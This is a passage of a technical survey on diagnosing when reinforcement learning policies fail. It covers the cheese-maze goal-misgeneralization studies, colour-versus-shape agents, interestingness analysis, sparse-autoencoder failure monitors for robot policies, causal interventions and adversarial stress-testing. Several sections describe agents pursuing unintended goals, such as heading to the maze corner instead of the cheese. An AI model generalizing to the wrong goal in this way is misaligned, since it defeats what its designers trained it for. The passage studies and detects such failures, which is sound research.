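The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did pass, but it has weaker support than the other two features. When Grietzer and Turner ran another 10,000 mazes, dropping it did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also fitted the three-feature model to 13 of the 15 agents, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficient for this distance was negative for nine agents, zero for three and positive for one, while the coefficients for the other two features were negative for all 13.

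### Editing the mazes

The researchers also changed mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse reliably became less likely to set off towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move. Whether the mouse eventually got the cheese would have been a misleading measure, because a policy that moves partly at random has more chances to go astray on a long path, even if its tendency to head for the cheese is just as strong.

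Grietzer and Turner report similar experience with edits to the distance between the cheese and the corner. Turner and colleagues show one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour to pick up cheese near the corner, and another where the cheese is farther from the corner and the mouse won't go two squares out of its way. Edits that change only the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese are harder to make, and the few they tried had mixed results.

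These edits are better evidence of causation than any of the regressions, but the researchers made them informally and don't report how many they tried or how often each one worked.

### One goal or several

Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy has several goals, each active in some contexts. They base this interpretation on shard theory, which models an agent as a collection of "shards", learned influences on decisions that switch on in particular situations. In training, the mouse earned its reward by moving towards cheese that was nearby and near the corner. Under shard theory, cheese-seeking should therefore be strongest in similar situations, and the signs of the three coefficients are consistent with this.

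Predicting the mouse's choice from the maze is not enough to show that the mouse has more than one goal. A shopper whose only goal is to buy the cheapest bread will go to different shops as prices change, and an observer could predict which one from the prices.

The simplest rival theory gives the mouse a single utility function with discounting. The cheese is worth a fixed amount C, the corner is worth a fixed amount K, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number slightly below 1. At the decision square the mouse compares Cγ^a with Kγ^b and goes for the cheese when

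ln(C/K) > (a − b) · ln(1/γ)

Under the rival theory, only the difference in length between the walk to the cheese and the walk to the corner matters. It predicts that a longer walk to the cheese makes the agent less likely to go there, which the regressions and the edited mazes both support. It also predicts that a longer walk to the corner makes the agent more likely to go to the cheese. Grietzer and Turner set this second effect aside as an artifact, which removed a piece of evidence for the theory.

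The simple version still fails, because straight-line distances should have no effect once the regression includes both walking distances. When Grietzer and Turner added the walking distance from the cheese to the corner to their three features, the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner kept a large negative coefficient, −2.181. The pair of mazes with detours also counts against the simple version, because the mouse accepted the longer detour and refused the shorter one, even though the corner was presumably farther away in the second maze.

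Grietzer and Turner suggest a more elaborate utility function that might still explain the mouse's behaviour. The mouse could receive some value on every turn for being near the corner and a fixed bonus for the cheese, discount the future, and not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Cheese near the corner would then be attractive because the mouse gives up little by fetching it. They doubt that this function would fit the data in detail, but think it deserves a fair test. They also point out that choices at the decision square can't show whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves, which would count against any single utility function. Testing for such a change requires comparing the mouse's choices at several places in the same maze.

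Turner adds an argument from training. Reaching the five-by-five region earned no reward unless the mouse then found the cheese, so an agent that only wanted to reach the corner would have done badly. This agent found the cheese in nearly every training episode. The argument rules out the corner as its sole goal, but not a single utility function that values both the corner and the cheese.

A commenter on Grietzer and Turner's post objected that the mixed behaviour might occur only with a narrow training setup, and predicted that an agent trained with slightly more variety would simply find the cheese. Turner replied that even the agent with the 15-by-15 region sometimes went elsewhere.

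The data rule out the simplest discounting model but don't show whether the mouse has several goals or one complicated one. The distances matter more than this distinction for predicting where the mouse will go.

### Inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, and in 11 of them the high values follow the cheese when it is moved around the maze. To test whether the policy uses these 11 channels, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze and ran the rest of the network. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

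The policy therefore uses these channels to locate the cheese, although the 11% suggests that they also carry other information. A policy with a single utility function would also need to represent the cheese's location, so the finding is compatible with both theories. One reader of the first post similarly suggested that a channel like this might encode the agent's belief about the cheese rather than its motivation to seek it.

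### Other seeds and other training

Nearly all the detailed results describe one trained network, and another maze experiment shows that networks trained in the same way can behave differently. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated this in a simpler maze with 100 agents whose training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many chose it and others chose the gem.

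Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace most of this to how computers store colour. Yellow combines the red and green channels of an image, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that uses the green channel will also detect a green line, so its apparent preference for shape is really a preference for green. The reward doesn't favour either channel, so the seed can determine which one the agent uses. In another set of 512 agents, they found behaviours that only one agent showed. A condition found for one network may therefore not hold for another trained by the same procedure. This is somewhat less of a concern for the maze results, because two of the three features kept their signs across 13 agents, but those agents also differed in where the cheese appeared during training.

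Changing the training method can also reduce the problem. If the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of training mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner loses very little average reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents to keep their worst regret low, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a maze and the most it could have got. A second program searches for mazes with high regret and trains the agent on them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so those mazes come up more often in training.

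In one version of the cheese maze, ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents unless the cheese was away from the corner in at least about 10% of mazes. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked with even fewer. They can fail when such mazes are rarer, or when the program that picks the mazes misjudges how much reward was possible. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of regret were poor. The program that picks the mazes also searches for the conditions under which the policy goes wrong, but it uses them to change the policy and doesn't describe them.

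## Using the agent's internal signals

The maze researchers had to choose a behaviour, reaching the cheese, before looking for its conditions. Another approach starts from numbers that a trained agent's networks compute at every step, such as the probability of each action. An analyst groups episodes in which these numbers follow similar patterns, then works out what the episodes in each group have in common. This can reveal conditions for behaviours that nobody thought to define.

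### Interestingness analysis

Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this approach interestingness analysis. Their program runs a trained policy many times and converts the networks' outputs into readings, most of them on a scale from −1 to 1. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, describe seven kinds of reading:

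| Dimension | Meaning of a high reading | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The predicted return is high | Value network |
| Confidence | The policy strongly favours a few actions | Action probabilities |
| Goal conduciveness | The predicted return is rising quickly | Recent changes in value |
| Incongruity | The last step went better than predicted | Reward and two successive values |
| Riskiness | The choice of action matters a lot | Gap between actions' values or probabilities |
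| Stochasticity | The same action can lead to different returns | Predicted distribution of returns |
| Familiarity | Several world models agree about the next state | A set of separately trained world models |

Confidence depends on the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. With n possible actions,

C = 1 − 2J, where J = −Σ p log p / log n

If a policy with four actions puts all its probability on one of them, C is 1. An even split between two actions gives 0, and an even split among all four gives −1.

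Goal conduciveness is sin(arctan(100 · dV/dt)), where V is the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A rise of 1% of the value's range in one step gives 0.71, so small changes are easy to see. Incongruity is (r + γV(now) − V(one step ago)) / (range of rewards), where r is the latest reward and γ is the discount factor. It is close to zero when events match the value network's predictions.

Riskiness is less convincing. For policies like the StarCraft agent below, the program computes it as 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely actions. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that riskiness could reveal situations where one action is especially bad, but the formula ignores the worst action. If three actions each have a probability of 33% and a fourth has 1%, riskiness is −1, its lowest possible value.

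### From clusters to conditions

Sequeira and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on a combat scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent has to destroy an enemy command centre. It starts with infantry, either Marines or Marauders, and can capture other buildings to gain tanks or Banshees, which are aircraft. Banshees are valuable because they fly over obstacles and the command centre has no anti-aircraft defences. Over 1,000 episodes with random starting conditions, the agent destroyed the command centre in 36%, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%.

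The policy gives separate orders to each of the four unit types, so the program computes confidence and riskiness for each type as well as on average, which makes 13 readings per step. It compares episodes using dynamic time warping, which stretches their timelines to line up similar readings. Two episodes can then count as similar even if the same pattern unfolds faster in one. The program repeatedly merges the closest groups of episodes, and the researchers used a silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are, to help choose where to stop. Eight clusters scored best, but one contained a single episode, so they used the next-best grouping, which had seven.

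The researchers then examined what happened in each cluster:

| Typical events | Mean value | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marauders attack and fail | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Marauders gain tanks, then wander | −0.71 | −0.37 |
| Marines attack the command centre if the way is clear, or die attacking another building | −0.39 | 0.31 |
| Marines gain tanks, then die in a second attack while the tanks wander | −0.69 | −0.26 |
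| Marines gain Banshees, which destroy the command centre | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| The same, but all the Marines die (three episodes) | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Marines capture both side buildings, gain tanks, then wander | −0.65 | −0.25 |

In all three clusters where the agent gained tanks, mean confidence was negative and units ended up wandering, a behaviour nobody had defined beforehand. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the agent hadn't learned to use tanks well.

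The paper also lists having Banshees and the type of starting infantry as conditions. Having Banshees depends partly on what the agent does, so the underlying environment factor is whether the map contains a building that supplies them. The split by infantry type may partly result from the method, since many of the 13 readings concern particular unit types. The paper doesn't give the clusters' success rates, so a reader can't compare P(behaviour | condition) with the base rate.

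The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters. In the game Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, Sequeira and Gervasio treated each life as an episode and clustered 1,000 episodes by their average readings. Fourteen clusters gave the best silhouette score, but they chose five for a better balance between the number of clusters and their size. In one cluster of 63 episodes, few bricks were left and the agent lost the ball near the bottom right. This is a concrete condition, but all 63 episodes had the same score and the same length, 166 steps. They may be repeats of a single sequence of play, in which case they count as one observation.

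### Crediting task elements with SHAP

The researchers use SHAP values to identify which part of a scene produced an unusual reading, since a cluster doesn't show this. SHAP values are adapted from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the original method with a parliament of 100 seats. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, so any two parties form a majority. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join creates the majority and gets the credit. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

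*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies the same averaging to a model's prediction, with features in place of parties. In the warehouse example, the failure rate is 20% overall and 80% when the light is dim and pallets block the aisle, which leaves 60 percentage points to explain. Learning about the light first raises the predicted failure rate from 20% to 60%, and learning about the pallets then raises it to 80%. Learning about the pallets first raises it from 20% to 80%, and the light then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the light gets 20 points of credit and the pallets get 40.

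The light gets credit even though it has no effect on failures, because dim light and pallets tend to occur together. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, and here it would correctly give all 60 points to the pallets. As with decision trees, neither method helps if nobody recorded the pallets.

For StarCraft, Sequeira and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each reading from 529 features, including distances, the health of units and their current orders. They then used SHAP values to estimate how much each feature contributed to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. In one episode, the agent's confidence in its orders for Banshees dropped suddenly around step 85. The features that contributed most, together with the replay, showed that the Banshees had turned away from the command centre while the agent's units began attacking enemy Marauders.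 The researchers think the aircraft had to help the ground units. They suggest retraining the agent to keep its ground units out of fights when it has Banshees.

The ground battle is a plausible condition for low confidence, but the features include the agent's own orders, so part of the explanation may describe the agent's hesitation rather than its cause. Testing this would require rerunning the episode without the ground battle. The explanations also account only for the readings, which may not reflect performance. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek showed that Shapley values for a value function explain its predictions but not how the agent behaves or how well it performs.

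### Sparse autoencoders

Interestingness analysis mostly uses the networks' outputs. Their intermediate activations contain more information but are harder to read, because a network can represent more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts a list of activations x into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and uses these to rebuild x. Training minimises

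‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and αᵢ is the strength of feature i. The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second pushes features towards zero. Training needs no labels, but somebody still has to find out what each feature means.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an agent trained first on scripted moves and then by reinforcement learning. The agent sorts shapes into buckets under one of two hidden rules, and can identify the rule only from whether the game accepts its moves. One feature was active when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1. That move is correct under only one of the rules and worked about half the time, so the feature marks a guess made before any feedback. The researchers did not test whether altering the feature changed the agent's choices.

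### MIND

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues did make such alterations in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026). Their method, MIND, monitors robot policies that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They tested it on OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, which learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The LingBot-VLA family, for example, learned from about 20,000 hours of real robot data, according to *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026). The results may therefore not carry over to policies trained on reward.

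For OpenVLA, the autoencoder turns 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. MIND names features from a prepared list of facts, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper closes next". The facts come from the simulator or, on the real robot, from joint sensors and camera images. MIND names a feature after a fact if the fact is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires, and the feature fires at least 5% of the times the fact is true. The name must pass the same test on new episodes.

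To test whether the policy uses a feature, the researchers hold it at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the robot moves. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movement features, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Altering other features had little effect. In π0.5, strengthening a feature named for movement along +x cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, even though the feature predicts that movement accurately. A label that predicts behaviour well can therefore be a poor guide to what happens when the feature is changed.

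MIND's alarm uses whether each named feature is active, how often it has been active recently and how often it switches on and off. Unlike the clustering, it learns from episodes that the researchers have labelled as successes or failures. The table compares its AUROC with that of an alarm that uses all the activations. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed episode gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

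| Policy and task | Named features | All activations | False alarms with named features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3% |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.89 | 0.91 | 5% |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5% |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 | 3% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 | 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 | 2% |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 | 13% |
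| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

The named features do about as well as the full activations, and they make the alarm easier to interpret. The hardware results, from 19 attempts with the pot and 22 with the cups, are weak, and their 95% intervals include 0.5. One variant of the alarm reached 0.84 on the pot task, but it was the best of several. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to the operator stopping the robot about two seconds after an attempt went wrong, which left little of each failure to learn from.

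A language model turns the alarm's evidence into a short diagnosis, for example that the policy closed the gripper while no feature for a grasped bowl was active. It identified the correct failure type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of facts, which doesn't cover the stages that distinguish the failure types. The 5% threshold may also contribute, because a feature can be inactive most of the time that its fact is true. Its inactivity is therefore weak evidence that the fact is false.

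These diagnoses describe the policy's internal state, not the environments in which it fails. All 14 failures with the cups came from one arrangement of the objects, an environment condition that the researchers could find from the record of attempts without looking inside the network.

### Early warnings and confident mistakes

For π0.5 in simulation, half of MIND's alarms came at least 10 steps after the failure had begun. Warning earlier is harder. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) also used a sparse autoencoder on OpenVLA, and estimated when each failed episode became unrecoverable by restarting the policy from saved simulator states. Before that point, their predictor had an AUROC of 0.71. A sensitive setting warned in time of 88% of failures but also raised an alarm in 64% of successful episodes. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to 14% but also reduced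 timely warnings to 33%.

A policy can perform well even when its confidence is low. Sequeira and Gervasio trained a simulated one-legged robot that hopped very well with a mean confidence of −0.8. Its confidence about the foot joint was lowest in mid-air, when the foot has little effect. Its familiarity stayed close to 1, but they ran the robot only in its usual environment, so they did not test whether familiarity falls in an unfamiliar one.

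The opposite error, in which the policy is confident but wrong, is more dangerous. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a reinforcement learning agent in the platform game CoinRun, with the coin always at the far right. They then moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert policy for help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty. The agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking equally often at random times worked better, and using anomaly scores from the policy's activations to decide when to ask worked only about as well as asking at random.

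The network may not have represented the coin. A controller trained on the test levels to decide when to ask, using only the agent's activations, asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of steps) than when it was absent (13.4%). A controller given the game's images asked only when the coin was present. The maze agent did have channels that tracked the cheese, but the cheese's position had varied during its training. The coin was always in the same place during training, so an agent could earn the reward without detecting it.

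Internal signals also did poorly in a broader comparison. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, and no method was best in more than three. When they trained controllers directly on the test environments, controllers whose inputs included the raw observations did better than those using only internal signals in 15 of the 19.

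## Changing the environment and rerunning the policy

Intervening on the environment can separate the effects of two features that always occurred together in the recordings, even though analysing the recorded data cannot.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, demonstrated this with two agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent walks up a T-shaped corridor and turns left or right to reach a rewarded pill. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left with one floor type and on the right with the other. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor type and pill side.

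In mazes like those A trained in, the two agents look the same. The researchers then set the pill's side or the floor type at random, without changing the other, and estimated these probabilities from 1,000 rollouts:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the researchers put the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
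| Goes left when the researchers lay the floor that used to go with left | 0.996 | 0.515 |

Agent A follows the floor, and agent B follows the pill. The first row is an ordinary conditional probability, P(left | pill left). The second is P(left | do(pill left)), where "do" means that the experimenter set the pill's position. The two are related by

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(left | floor f, pill left) · P(floor f)

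To calculate the sum, we need to know how the agent behaves on both floors with the pill on the left, but the recordings contain only one of those combinations, so the analyst has to create the other. Agent A nearly always goes left on one floor and nearly never on the other, so the average is about a half. In the earlier warehouse example, an analyst could separate the effect of pallets from that of light without creating a new combination, because some bright aisles had pallets too.

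Researchers can also intervene in the middle of an episode. In another of the experiments, a cue at the start of a wide corridor showed which way to turn at the end, and the agent could see only one square around itself. One agent had an internal memory and one did not, yet both turned correctly at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory walked along the wall on the side where it would later turn, so the wall served as a reminder. When the researchers pushed each agent across to the opposite wall, the one with memory still turned correctly with a probability of 0.996. For the agent without memory, the probability fell to 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other.

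### Repeated runs and combined changes

One rerun per condition is rarely enough, because the policy and the environment are often partly random. Suppose a robot fails in 20% of runs in bright light and 30% in dim light. With 50 runs of each, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 500 runs of each, the margin is about 5 points.

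Reusing the random numbers also helps. Déletang and colleagues' simulator stores each episode's random seed, so an analyst can rewind the episode, change one thing and replay it with the same draws. Any difference in the outcome is then due to the change, not luck. This helps less as the two runs diverge and use the same draws for different events.

Changing only one feature of the environment takes care. For example, moving a pallet into an aisle also changes the shadows and the robot's route. When the maze researchers edited mazes by hand, they had to lengthen a path while keeping the straight-line distances the same.

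Changing factors one at a time can also miss the conditions that matter most. Here are invented failure rates for a robot that can cope with dim light or a wet floor, but not both:

| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 2% | 3% |
| Dim light | 3% | 80% |

An engineer who starts from a bright, dry warehouse and changes one factor at a time sees the failure rate rise from 2% to 3% each time. If the effects added up, changing both factors would give 4%, but it gives 80%. The other 76 points come from an interaction that appears only when both factors change at once. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors, and ten factors with two settings each have 1,024. Testing the usual settings, each single change and each pair of changes requires only 56 tests, but misses any condition that needs three or more changes.

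These designs depend on someone having already listed the right factors. Déletang and colleagues point out that discovering that agent A follows the floor can be much harder than discovering that it ignores the pill.

### Changing the environment until the agent does what was expected

People often want an explanation when an agent does something surprising. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) search for changes to the environment that would make the agent behave as the observer expected. In their main example, an observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The program lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but it still makes the detour. The program then lets the taxi move without fuel and retrains it, and it drives straight to the passenger. The explanation is that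 the taxi needed fuel, which the observer didn't know.

The formal problem has four parts: a model M of the environment, a learning algorithm that returns a policy for any environment, the policy π̃ that the observer expects, and a list of allowed changes, or transforms. The expected policy may cover only some states. The program looks for a sequence of transforms that turns M into a new environment M′, where the learning algorithm produces a policy π′ with

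π′(φ(s)) = ψ(π̃(s)) for every state s that π̃ covers

Here φ and ψ translate the original states and actions into those of M′. Many sequences may satisfy this condition, and an explanation that rewrites the whole environment is not useful. The program therefore picks the sequence with the smallest distance between M and M′, which in the experiments was the number of single changes. The transforms include ignoring a variable such as the fuel level, removing one of an action's requirements or some of its effects, and making a random action always have its most likely outcome.

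The search works like Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route. It begins at the original environment, adds one transform at a time, always extends the sequence with the lowest total weight so far, and stops at the first one that produces the expected behaviour. Each step requires training an agent. With 20 transforms and at most three used together, there are 1,350 combinations even if order doesn't matter. The researchers trained their agents for at least 600,000 episodes per environment.

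They therefore added two shortcuts. One starts training from the policy already learned in the previous environment. The other tests transforms in groups, so if removing every wall changes nothing, the program doesn't test each wall separately. In tests on 12 environments, the search without shortcuts matched the expected behaviour most closely, but in one puzzle it took more than seven times as long as the search with both. In its worst single-agent environment, the search with both shortcuts matched the expected action in 84% of the relevant states.

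The observers in these tests were planning programs with some information removed, such as the need for fuel. The list of transforms was therefore likely to contain the right answer, but it might not if the observer were a human with a vaguer misunderstanding.

A more basic limit for anyone studying a trained policy is that the agent learns afresh in every changed environment. The method therefore explains why training in the original environment leads to the detour, but not what the trained policy responds to. A taxi that has learned to visit the fuel station might keep doing so when it no longer needs fuel. Finding out would require running the old policy in the new environment without retraining.

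### Disturbing the actions

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add small random shifts to a fixed policy's actions instead of changing its environment. At each step the policy chooses Aₜ, and the program carries out Aₜ + δAₜ, where δAₜ is the shift. The researchers made the shifts about as large as they could without seriously harming performance.

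The program then compresses each episode's states and actions into a single number Z, chosen so that the shifts affect total reward linearly through Z. It learns two maps. One gives the contribution of each state and action at each time step to Z, and the other gives the contribution of each shift. To keep the maps easy to interpret, it builds them by adding up separate terms for each variable and time step. Kekić and colleagues prove that if an exact reduction of this kind exists, it is unique for a broad class of models, apart from its scale and zero point.

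The method was tested on two policies for swinging up a pendulum. The first received more reward when it swung clockwise from the lower right than when it swung anticlockwise from the lower left, although the task is symmetric and the starting positions were uniformly random. The second let the pendulum tip over at the top, then swung it through a full circle to recover. The map for the shifts correctly indicated that more negative torque near the end would help.

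In simulated table tennis, a robot arm did worse when it swung forward too early, when the ball travelled towards the outer edge of the table, and when the ball bounced close to the net. In a plot of 400 missed balls, more passed above the racket or on its outer side than below it or on its inner side, which is consistent with the two findings about the ball.

The method looks for what affects reward, so it can show that swinging early loses points, but not why the policy swings early. It also finds some environment conditions, such as the pendulum's starting side and the path of the ball, but the random shifts don't test these because they change only the actions. The pendulum result is still good causal evidence, since randomising the starting position is as good as intervening on it. For the ball, varying the launch direction and the bounce separately would give clearer evidence.

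Collecting the data also takes a lot of computation. For each task the researchers ran 100 episodes under each of 100,000 patterns of shifts, or ten million episodes in total. This took about 150 processor-core hours for each pendulum policy and 3,400 for table tennis.

### Training a second agent to find failures

When there are too many environments to test, a program can learn which ones to try. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used an early version of this idea on prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system. A tester trained by reinforcement learning chooses the disturbances at each step of a simulation, such as the wind or the movements of another vehicle. It receives a bonus if the aircraft nearly collide, and otherwise a penalty that grows with how far apart they stayed. At every step it also receives log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability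 of the disturbance x in state s. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the tester learns to find the most likely path to a failure. A variant looks for cases where a new system fails and an older one doesn't.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and showed that a deep reinforcement learning tester found more probable failures than the tree search used before, with less computation. However, a tester rewarded for choosing likely events may learn to choose only those and never find a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020). They used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for hard exploration problems, and it found collisions with a crossing pedestrian that other reinforcement learning methods missed, without any reward for getting the car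 close to the pedestrian.

Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, apply the idea to robot arms that lift, stack and place objects. They trained a tester with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It picks variations such as a black table, lighting at 50% or a larger table, and adds them one after another until the robot fails. Most of the robot policies they tested had learned by imitating demonstrations. One of the exceptions was BCQ, which uses reinforcement learning on recorded data.

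A second version of RoboMD can handle variations that nobody listed in advance. The researchers first record successful and failed rollouts, then train a network to convert each rollout's images and a text description into 512 numbers, so that rollouts with the same outcome lie close together. The tester then moves through this space, gaining reward near failures and losing it near successes. It also loses reward for straying far from the recorded cases or choosing the same point repeatedly. The search runs no new rollouts and takes the outcome at each point from the nearest recorded case, so any failure it finds is a prediction that still needs to be confirmed with a rollout.

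The researchers compared RoboMD with other methods by testing how often each method could identify the failure in 500 pairs of one success and one failure. Random guessing would be right half the time. The robot policies in this comparison had learned by imitation.

| Method | Average accuracy over three tasks |
|---|---|
| RoboMD with PPO | 81% |
| RoboMD with A2C, another learning algorithm | 75% |
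| RoboMD with SAC, another learning algorithm | 52% |
| GPT-4o with five worked examples | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% |
| Qwen2-VL | 38% |
| Two small image classifiers | 51% and 48% |

The vision-language models all date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current ones could do. A more useful baseline would be to run the robot many times under each known variation and rank the variations by failure rate. The results also depended heavily on the learning algorithm, and with SAC the method was barely better than guessing.

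RoboMD's accuracy ranged from 61.5% to 88% across five kinds of robot policy and four tasks. Its average accuracy was lowest, at 67%, for BCQ, the only one of the five trained by reinforcement learning. On 21 variations that were not in the tester's training, accuracy was between 61% and 80%, depending on the task and policy. On a real robot arm, RoboMD correctly ranked four objects, including one that was new to it (bread), by how likely the robot was to fail with them.

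Further training on failures improved a lifting policy that had been trained by imitation. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 93% after training on the failures RoboMD ranked highest, and from 68% to 85% after training on all the known failures. The highest-ranked failures took up 1.3 gigabytes of data, compared with 9.0 gigabytes for the full set.

Sagar and colleagues also treat the tester's probability of choosing a variation as a measure of how likely the robot is to fail under it. The ranking of the variations may be informative, but the probabilities are not failure rates. If a robot fails 80% of the time with a black table and 75% with a red one, a tester that maximises its reward will learn to choose black almost every time. The tester's probabilities must also add up to 100% across all the variations, so they cannot all be high even if the robot fails most of the time under every variation.

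### Searching for variety

*Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) describes REACT, which searches for varied behaviour rather than failure. It looks for starting positions from which a policy behaves in different ways, so that a person can learn how the policy tends to behave from a few examples. REACT begins with ten random starting positions, each written as a string of bits. In every generation it flips some bits, combines parts of different strings, runs the policy from the new positions, and keeps the ten with the best scores. A position scores well if its trajectory is far from the others on the map, or if the trajectory differs from them in how many places the agent visits and how strongly the policy favours the actions it takes.

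The researchers judged each set of ten by how much its trajectories' returns differed, giving longer trajectories more weight. They call this measure "fidelity", although it doesn't test whether the examples represent the policy faithfully. All the policies had trained from a single starting position.

| Policy | Random starts | REACT after 40 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Empty grid, training stopped early | 0.35 | 0.75 |
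| Grid with holes | 1.5 | just over 2 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 training steps | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 training steps | 1.5 | about 1.5 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 training steps | 0.17 | about 0.17 |

In the last row, the arm could already reach its target from a wide range of positions, so there was little variety left to find, and the result does not necessarily show a fault in the search. On the empty grid, REACT found starting positions from which the agent stood still, and random starts sometimes missed these.

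The comparison favours REACT because the random baseline is REACT's first ten positions, before any evolution. A fairer baseline would run the policy from as many random starting positions as REACT tries over 40 generations and keep the ten most varied. The empty grid has only 81 possible starting positions, so one could also run the policy from all of them.

### Best, worst and most probable scenarios

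Even from a fixed starting position, chance events can lead to very different outcomes. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, describe what could happen over the next k steps with three scenarios: the one with the highest reward, the one with the lowest, and the most probable. A scenario's probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's action and the environment's response at every step. The user can exclude actions and responses that are much less likely than the most likely alternative.

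Saulières and colleagues prove that finding these scenarios exactly is W[1]-hard in the length k. This means that, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is wrong, no algorithm can find them in time f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the size of the problem and c is a constant that doesn't depend on k.

The proof uses cliques, which are sets of points in a network that all have direct links to one another. An agent does nothing while the environment moves it along random links. After k steps, its reward is the number of pairs of visited points without a direct link. With k = 3 and four different points visited, there are six pairs, and the reward is zero only if all six have links. A worst case with zero reward therefore exists exactly when the network contains a clique of k + 1 points that includes the start. A fast way to find worst cases would also be a fast way to find cliques, and finding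 cliques is known to be W[1]-hard.

The researchers approximate the extremes by treating the environment as a second agent. A hostile environment is trained by reinforcement learning to choose chance events that hurt the policy, and a favourable one to choose events that help it. Both can choose only events that could really happen. After training, the time needed to produce a scenario grows only linearly with its length. This version requires a policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

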